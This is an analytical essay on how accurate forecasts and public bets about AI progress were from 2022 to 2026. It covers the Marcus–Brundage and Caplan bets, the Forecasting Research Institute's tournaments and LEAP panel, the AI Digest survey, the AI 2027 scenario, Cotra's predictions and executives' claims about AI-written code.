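In November 2025 the institute reported the answers as if they were probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Two online critics, one of them the pseudonymous writer titotal, pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecaster can expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

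A simple formula shows how far apart the two can be. Let q be the probability that progress really is rapid. Let s1 be the share of panellists who would choose the rapid scenario in that case, and s0 the share who would choose it anyway if progress were slower. The expected share is

q × s1 + (1 − q) × s0

Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 95% of the panel to choose "rapid progress" if it happens and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her expected share is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15%, or 23%. Another forecaster gives rapid progress a 25% chance and expects shares of 80% and 4%. His expected share is also 23%. Both would give the same answer on the survey, although he thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as she does.

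The two numbers match for every value of q only if the panel will vote unanimously for whichever scenario comes true. Even then, the wording did not make clear whether respondents should give the most likely share of the vote or the average share. If someone is 51% sure of obviously rapid progress and otherwise expects almost none, the most likely share for the rapid scenario is 100%, but the average is 51%.

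A co-author of the report at first defended the use of probabilities, arguing that a prediction of the panel's judgement can stand in for a prediction of the event. By early December, however, the institute had reworded the result to match what respondents had predicted. The corrected version, which is less striking, said that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that AI most closely matched the rapid scenario.

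The correction can't remove the ambiguity in the scenarios. One critic thought that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, while some panellists thought that AI had already matched that scenario in 2025. If informed people disagree this much about the present, the 2030 vote will depend partly on how panellists read the descriptions. Panellists may also get used to better models and call progress "moderate" when they would once have called it "rapid". To do well on the question, forecasters have to predict these reactions as well as the technology.

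### Bets between two people

Two people making a private bet can write terms that fit their disagreement. On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus made such a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

Ordinary adults can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film, answering questions about a novel or learning a new video game within hours. AI must also write accurate short biographies, legal briefs with no invented cases and over 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The hardest tasks are to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, make a Nobel-calibre discovery and translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Brundage loses if AI fails at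 more than two tasks, so it must do at least two of these last four, including at least one of the book, screenplay and discovery.

If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. If the ten tasks were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would need about an 89% chance of success to give him those odds of winning. Success on one task is surely related to success on the others, so this is only a rough guide to how confident he had to be. Both men promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the winner decides where all $22,000 goes.

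Other forecasters doubted Brundage early on. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance and Marcus 83%. Forecasters on a related Metaculus question were much more optimistic about AI, giving a 96% chance that it would achieve more than two of Marcus's milestones before 2030. The gap shows how much the bet's requirement of eight tasks and its 2027 deadline lower Brundage's odds.

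The judges, whom both men must agree on, can take months to decide. They can count a task as done even if nobody has tried it, provided they think AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Brundage therefore won't lose merely because no company wanted to build an AI biographer, but the judges may have to decide what a system could have done.

Marcus and Brundage later had to clarify some terms, including that biographies and obituaries should match the length and quality of those in *The New York Times*. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they revised it to cover 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, with success required on all 20. The papers should use only theorems and definitions that are in existing libraries of formal mathematics, or that someone can trace back to those libraries with a limited amount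 of extra reading (the limit was still "TBA").

With about a year left, Brundage has not won, but some tasks are closer than others. Marcus (2026), one of the bettors, wrote in September in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks AI had solved still looked like "approximately zero". The mathematical results of October and November came later, and they make the proof task look much closer. They less clearly satisfy the discovery task, which allows "little or no human involvement". Levent Alpöge guided Claude for months on the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof probably fails the condition, although judges could consider some of OpenAI's other results.

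The easier tasks also depend on strict wording. AI has to answer questions about novels "reliably" and write biographies without obvious hallucinations. Judges might disagree about whether a model that gets 98 of 100 questions right is reliable.

Scott Alexander bet that an image model would draw at least three of five described scenes correctly. In September 2022 he announced that he had won, as he recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, because he thought Google's Imagen had managed the scenes with a cat, a llama and a basketball. The evaluators accepted only the cat, since they found no clear bell on the llama's tail and the basketball was more orange than red. In January 2024 they checked newer models for the same small details, although the bet was meant to test whether image models could understand a complicated description.

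Sometimes the loser concedes, so no one has to judge the bet. In 2025, Litt bet against AI writing a mathematics paper good enough for a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026 that he had conceded.

### Caplan's exams

The economist Bryan Caplan based a bet about AI on the exams he gives his students. After ChatGPT got a D on his autumn 2022 labour economics midterm, he bet Barnett $500 at even odds. Barnett wins if an AI he selects gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. *AI Bet!* sets a deadline of 30 January 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each exam, and an A− counts as an A. Caplan grades the answers, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, who may replace an unfairly graded exam with an older one.

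Three months later a reader gave the original exam to GPT-4, which scored 73 out of 100. An A required 60, and the score would have placed fourth in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he had expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He gave himself a 10–15% chance of still winning the bet through luck.

These estimates show how completely he had changed his mind. If the AI has a chance p of an A on each exam, and the exams are independent, Barnett's chance of winning is

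p^6 + 6 × p^5 × (1 − p)

The first term is the chance of six As and the second is the chance of exactly five. An even mixture of As and Bs means p = 0.5, which gives Barnett an 11% chance of winning. With p = 0.9, his chance is 89%. After a single exam, Caplan had therefore gone from thinking Barnett would almost certainly lose to thinking Barnett would almost certainly win.

One A did not win the bet. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, was not yet sure that GPT-4 was good enough, because its margin was modest. A model can get very high grades on some exams and lower grades on others. In spring 2025, law professors at the University of Maryland gave their final exams to OpenAI's o3 and graded it on the same curve as their students. Its grades ranged from A+ to B, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026).

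Caplan had at first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his published answers in training. His autumn 2023 midterm avoided this problem because it was new. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave GPT-4 74 points out of 90, the top score. By February 2025, Manifold's traders gave him only a 7% chance of winning his bet with Barnett. The bet runs until 2029, but judging by the exams, Barnett has almost won.

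### From the claim to the question

Caplan's broader claim was that people overrate AI, because most new technologies fall short of what was promised. An A on an exam is weak evidence against this claim unless models would be unlikely to get an A if it were true. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to AI soon transforming the economy, and is sure that models would get As in that case. If she thinks they would have a 90% chance of getting As even without such a transformation, seeing the As should raise her estimate only to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90), or 22%. If she had put that chance at 10%, her estimate should rise to 71%.

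Caplan could therefore be wrong about exams and still doubt that AI will change the economy quickly. He has a separate bet on this with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan pays $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six. Output would have to grow about 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years, and Karnofsky believes he would have lost the same bet in every earlier 20-year period.

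They chose to go by actual output, even if official statistics differ. If autonomous AIs were building huge amounts of equipment in space and no country counted it, Caplan would have to include it. This keeps the test close to what Karnofsky means by AI making the world "extremely crazy", but Caplan, as the judge, has to estimate output himself.

Another economist, Benjamin Moll, bet on a simpler measure. He and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if real US output per person grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession would not count. MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. The test is much easier to check than Caplan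 and Karnofsky's, but MacAskill's side would lose even if AI caused several years of 10% growth, which would astonish most economists.

Many confident claims never become bets. On 31 August 2026 Elon Musk predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level. Marcus writes that he offered Musk a million-dollar bet on this, as he had on a similar prediction in 2024, and that Musk answered neither offer. To bet, they would have needed to agree on what would count as success, because a judge could not tell from Musk's wording whether a model that wrote excellent software but dull novels had fulfilled the prediction.

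## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Most people who made numerical forecasts of AI progress between 2022 and 2026 underestimated it, especially in mathematics and in the revenue of AI companies. But people who already expected fast progress came close on several benchmarks a year ahead, and they overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. The table lists the main forecasts that can be compared with a result. The earliest come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The latest have deadlines at the end of 2026, so their results are provisional.

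| Who forecast, and when | What | Forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, experts / superforecasters | Score reached on MATH | 21.4% / 9.3% chance | Happened | Too low |
| | Score reached on MMLU | 25% / 7.2% chance | Happened | Too low |
| | Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% / 20.1% chance | Happened | Too low |
| | Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% / 2.3% chance | Happened | Too low |
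| AI Digest survey, for the end of 2025 | RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| | OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| | Cybench | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| | Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | Too low |
| | Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
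| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too low |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| | OpenAI's revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | About $20bn | Slightly low |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours by February | Probably too low |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | Code written by AI within 3–6 months | 90% | About half at Anthropic after 7 months | Too high |

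### The 2022 tournament

The institute brought together 169 people, either superforecasters or specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, they answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had outcomes, which the institute compared with the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

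Four outcomes showed how able the models had become. Three were scores on benchmarks: the exam questions of MMLU, the competition problems of MATH, and QuALITY, on which models answer questions about long passages. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, experts had given the four results an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters only 9.7%.

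The institute looked up the probability forecasters had given each result after the result was known, so even an excellent forecaster would not have scored near 100%. If that probability means the chance of a result at least as good as the real one, a well-calibrated forecaster would sometimes have given 90% and sometimes 10%, and would have averaged about 50% over many questions. The experts averaged about 25% and the superforecasters about 10%.

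The superforecasters gave none of the four outcomes a probability above 20.1%. A calibrated group would do that badly about once in 600 tries if the questions were unrelated, and about once in five if all four results depended on a single surprise. The actual odds are somewhere in between, because the same improvements in training raised all the scores.

The participants overestimated progress in green technology in the same tournament, so they were not simply cautious about technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

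Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than the typical individual, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have produced very poor forecasts for the AI benchmarks.

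### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest surveyed a very different group, 421 people recruited mostly through X and its own newsletter. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Few groups expected faster progress, so if AI forecasts generally overstated progress, theirs should have been far too high.

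The survey respondents' benchmark forecasts were about right. Their median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and of the other three, two were too low and one was too high. Timing helped with FrontierMath, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to 24%. Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 275 answered after the announcement, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Most of them therefore had to foresee a further gain of about 17 percentage points rather than 39.

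The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, the set of hacking problems. The best score rose by 47 points during the year, while the median respondent had expected 27. The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of repairs to real software, is harder to explain. Respondents reasoned that o3 had already reached about 72%, that companies trained their models for this test, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI thinks all of these points were sound. Faulty problems probably did not limit scores to 81%, because 87% of the problems were each solved by at least one model in Epoch's own runs. No single model solved all of that 87%, however, and Epoch suggests that the shortfall may be partly due to chance.

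The respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangerous abilities. The medians were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The weapons forecast accounts for most of the error, because respondents did not expect models to give much help to people with only basic training.

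The survey's largest miss was on revenue, partly because of an out-of-date number. The organizers gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies' combined annualized revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve). But this included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $21.8 billion from the correct starting point. The old figure therefore explains around 40% of the gap between the forecast and the actual $30.4 billion. The rest is because respondents underestimated growth.

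Public concern rose much less than respondents expected. The share of Americans who named computers or technology as the country's most important problem rose from about 0.4% to 0.6%, while the median forecast was 2%. In a poll of 1,000 people, 0.6% is six people, so one or two answers could noticeably change the result. Even so, the forecast rise was at least six times the actual one.

Three of the people behind *AI 2027* did well in the survey. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st out of 413. But each overestimated progress on at least one benchmark, Vollmer on SWE-bench and Larsen and Kokotajlo on RE-Bench. AI Digest has since run another survey for 2026, with questions about benchmark scores, revenue, the speed-up of research and public opinion. It closed on 25 January, and the organizers can score the answers once the year is over.

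### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in mid-2025 to track how the same people's views change over time. It sends the panel a new set of questions about once a month, usually on a single theme such as science, robotics or security, and repeats some questions later. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

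The experts in that wave were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. More than half were economists or policy researchers, so the median "expert" forecast does not represent the view of people who build models. The median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the project's founding paper, found that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between people and the rest from each person's own uncertainty.

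Most of LEAP's questions are about 2030 or later, but some near-term ones already have informative results. One was about the best score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast 32% and was more optimistic than most of its members. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025. By September 2026 it had reached 94%, three points below his forecast for 2030.

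Another near-term question covered LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. That was about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

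This miss is smaller than the percentages suggest. A reader commented on the report that the set had only 15 problems, so each one is worth almost seven percentage points. At the time of the forecast, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts had in effect forecast two correct answers. GPT-5.2 solved five problems, including two that none of those models had solved. With so few problems, a model that scores 33% might have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

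The question depends on the best recorded score, so it will settle at 33% or higher however models score on later problems. That rule favours high forecasts, because each new model and each new set of problems is another chance of a lucky result. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025. The two figures may differ because the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro change over time. Both are far above the median forecast.

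The most recent of these questions was about METR's 80% time horizon. LEAP surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That was above the public's median forecast and about 18 minutes below the experts', with nearly eight months of the year left.

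The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours is consistent with METR's long-run doubling time of seven months. METR had measured much shorter doubling times for recent models, so the median expert either had not used those measurements or expected a slowdown. Todd forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and judged in October that the forecast was on track.

The panel's longer forecast implies a much sharper slowdown. The median expert gave 2030 as the year when a model would reach 8 hours at 80% success. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours takes about 1.2 doublings. If that took until 2030, each doubling would take between 29 and 39 months, at least four times as long as the long-run trend. The two medians may come from different people, so it's possible that no expert believed both. Superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028 and the public by 2037.

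LEAP's panellists have been raising some of their forecasts. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

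In the survey's ninth wave, which closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts gave 25% by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) did not count this, because both models were already out. Even so, anyone who had expected governments not to interfere with AI releases for years was essentially wrong.

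### *AI 2027*, graded by its authors

*AI 2027* is a story, but its authors included many dated numbers so that they could check them later. In early 2026 they calculated how quickly each number had moved relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning on schedule. They put the overall pace at about 0.65, so developments that take a year in the scenario would take about eighteen and a half months in reality.

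That figure depends on how AI Futures combined the predictions. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the average pace is 0.75 and the median 0.84. AI Futures preferred to average within each category first, which lowered the authors' own grade, because it considers computing power less informative than measures of what AI can do.

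Progress on SWE-bench was among the slowest relative to the forecast. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The forecast for METR's 80% time horizon is harder to grade because the published graph contained an error. The horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasting model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published graph.

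Revenue exceeded the scenario's forecasts. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with a forecast of $18 billion. In September 2026, Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to Todd, compared with $38 billion for the largest AI company in the scenario. Valuations at first rose much more slowly. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. But one of the scenario's authors later replied to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts that valuations seemed to be about on trend.

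The scenario also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. Most of this error was in the starting point. Its authors now think the tools of early 2025 helped less than they had assumed, so their estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 is close to their original figure for the start of the story. The scenario also gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, but in early 2026 its authors judged that the top American companies were at most two months apart.

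By August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised the overall estimate from 65% to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Progress may have sped up, but the update also stopped grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor one for SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping forecasts whose dates have passed makes sense when estimating the current pace, but it means the rise does not by itself show how much faster AI was improving.

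The update lists some clear misses. The largest was that the authors had expected many more Americans to name AI as a top problem. They had also written that by mid-2026 China's government would bring the country's AI projects together and make computing power a high priority, but they have seen no sign of this. In the story, the leading company can by then protect itself from major criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees, but the authors don't think Anthropic or OpenAI can. Their estimate that China's best models would be about six months behind looks roughly right.

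*AI 2027* describes the course of events its authors thought most likely, not their average expectation, and the most likely date for something can be much earlier than the median. When they published it, Lifland, one of the main authors, had a median date of 2030 for an AI that programs better than any human, about three years later than in the story. By the authors' calculation, AI would be able to replace a leading company's programmers around mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace. Events can therefore lag behind the scenario and still be ahead of what Lifland expected.

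### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey, but her errors differed from most people's. In a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had submitted her forecasts about a week before OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score. She underestimated revenue, forecasting about $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure.

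In January 2026 Cotra published new forecasts, including a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon. METR's long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours, and she added an allowance for faster recent growth. Within weeks, METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a suite that included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

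Her January forecast was probably too low, but the revised one may turn out too high. Faisal's account of METR's November update describes week-long tasks. If that means a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, the result would be well above her first median, at her original 80th percentile, and well below her revised median.

Her median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion, with an 80th percentile of $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed $100 billion by July. She described her median as roughly a fivefold increase, which would have been about $150 billion, but $110 billion is only 3.6 times her starting figure of $30.5 billion. She also forecast that the top score on Epoch's capabilities index would rise from 154 to 169. AI Futures put the current level at 161 in August, eight points below her forecast with under five months left.

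The most unusual part of Cotra's forecast was a list of ten tasks in five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each area by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she checked them on 13 August:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
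| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not done |
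| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. A simple count gives less support for this. She made the forecasts on 14 January, and by mid-August about 60% of the time to the deadline had passed. If an unfinished task had the same chance of being completed each week, an 80% chance by the deadline implies a 62% chance by mid-August, and a 20% chance implies 13%. The expected number of completed tasks by mid-August was therefore 3.1 of the easier ones and 0.6 of the harder ones. About three of the easier tasks had been completed, and one of the harder ones if the mathematics paper counts.

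There is a good argument for Cotra's reading. Models improve during the year, so AI should be more likely to first succeed at a task in November than in February, and three successes by August would then be ahead of schedule. But the count is rough, and several of the verdicts are uncertain. To her knowledge, no couple had let an AI plan their whole wedding, but she could not tell whether an agent had organized a child's party without anyone writing about it. On the mathematics paper, AI had found new proofs, but some people doubted that it could explain them well enough for a journal. Cotra relied heavily on two language models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, to help judge the results, and they sometimes disagreed.

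The differences between areas are probably more informative than the overall pace. Progress was clearly faster than she forecast in mathematics, a little faster in games, and roughly on schedule in logistics and video. She also notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

### What company leaders predicted

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within a year. He did not say whose code he meant. That October he said that the 90% forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but then said that it applied to many teams and not uniformly.

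Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) judged that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei was wrong to forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code, even on the generous reading that he meant only code at Anthropic. Redwood, an AI safety organization, drew on his statements and on conversations with Anthropic employees. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines added to the company's shared code, and a higher share counting single-use scripts.

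The share kept rising after the deadline. In January 2026 a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it was between 70% and 90% across the company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic's leaders put the total above 90% when scripts and experimental code are included, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026). Anthropic had therefore not clearly reached 90% of merged code fourteen months after Amodei forecast that it would take three to six. If scripts and experimental code count, his forecast was off by eight months at most, and perhaps by much less.

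If he meant code everywhere, he was much further off. Fortune reports that Microsoft's chief executive put the share of the company's code written by AI at about 30% in April 2025, and that a study published in January 2026 found AI had written about 29% of a sample of American code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Reaching 90% would also change less than one might expect. Redwood guessed that programmers at a company with that share would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that has little value.

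Other leaders' predictions are harder to grade because they were vaguer. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard from AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five well-known predictions by September. It marked only one as correct, the prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four it marked as wrong were Amodei's forecast about code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and an older prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

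One hit in five is poor, but the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the least careful. Its verdict on Altman is also debatable, because whether an agent has "joined the workforce" depends on whether it must do a whole job or only help someone do theirs. *AI 2027* had similarly predicted that AI would work more like an employee in 2025, with programming agents taking instructions and making large changes on their own. Its authors graded that prediction as fairly accurate.

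Todd judges the company leaders less harshly. He thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that it would have been reasonable to expect their six-month predictions to take six to eighteen months to come true. Amodei's forecast about code fits this rule if it covers only Anthropic, but not if it covers programmers in general.

Some of the boldest predictions are almost due. Anthropic's official position was that AI matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research gave this about a 6% chance. Fortune describes Amodei as expecting AI to beat people "in almost everything" by 2027. Both claims are much stronger than the one about code, and almost all of LEAP's forecasts are for far less progress.

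### Which way the errors ran

Todd's October 2026 review is the broadest comparison of these forecasters. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. By his own assessment, three of his five formal forecasts were on course to fall within the ranges he gave, and the other two were far too low. He had a stake in concluding that people underestimated progress, because he had argued in March 2025 that AGI was a serious possibility by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But the tournament and LEAP results support the same conclusion, and the institute that reported them has no such stake.

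His description of almost everyone as too slow fits the expert panels better than the enthusiasts. AI Digest's respondents were about right on benchmarks, Cotra's forecasts on the same questions were mostly too high, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred on most measures other than revenue. Forecasters may now be overcorrecting on revenue. Todd expects the leading companies to reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, but thinks this is the one forecast on which he may have been too optimistic. Superforecasters on LEAP had expected $90 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic, a figure the two companies passed by July.

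Forecasts of AI use at work were closer. Most LEAP panellists expected people to use AI for about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

Public concern is the clearest case of something forecasters repeatedly overestimated. AI Digest's respondents, Cotra and *AI 2027* all overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's main problem in 2025. Cotra again forecast 2% for December 2026, up from about 1% by her count, but AI Futures saw no progress on its measure of public concern by August. AI Futures now wonders whether it chose the wrong question, since AI seems a much bigger topic than it was a year earlier. People may have become more worried about AI while still worrying more about prices or immigration, and a poll that records only their first answer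 would miss that change.

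## Why were most forecasts too low, above all in mathematics?

The largest miss was on the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of them. In late summer 2025 LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help solve it. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

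AI researchers seemed to expect a longer wait. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. The previous year's survey gave a median of 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat, so researchers had not come to expect it sooner. Todd's own estimate of a 7% chance by December 2027 is nearly the same forecast as 2054, because if the chance is equal every year, an event with a 50% chance of happening within 30 years has about a 7% chance of happening in the first three.

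On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found a case in which the equations "blow up", and that the proof checker Lean verified the proof. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem, which comes from particle physics (Dan Kagan-Kans, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, November 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

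Less famous problems were solved too. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in six months, more than were solved between 1992 and 2025.

Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted this. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but many people make bold predictions about AI, so it is easy to find someone afterwards who was right.

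### Market prices before the news

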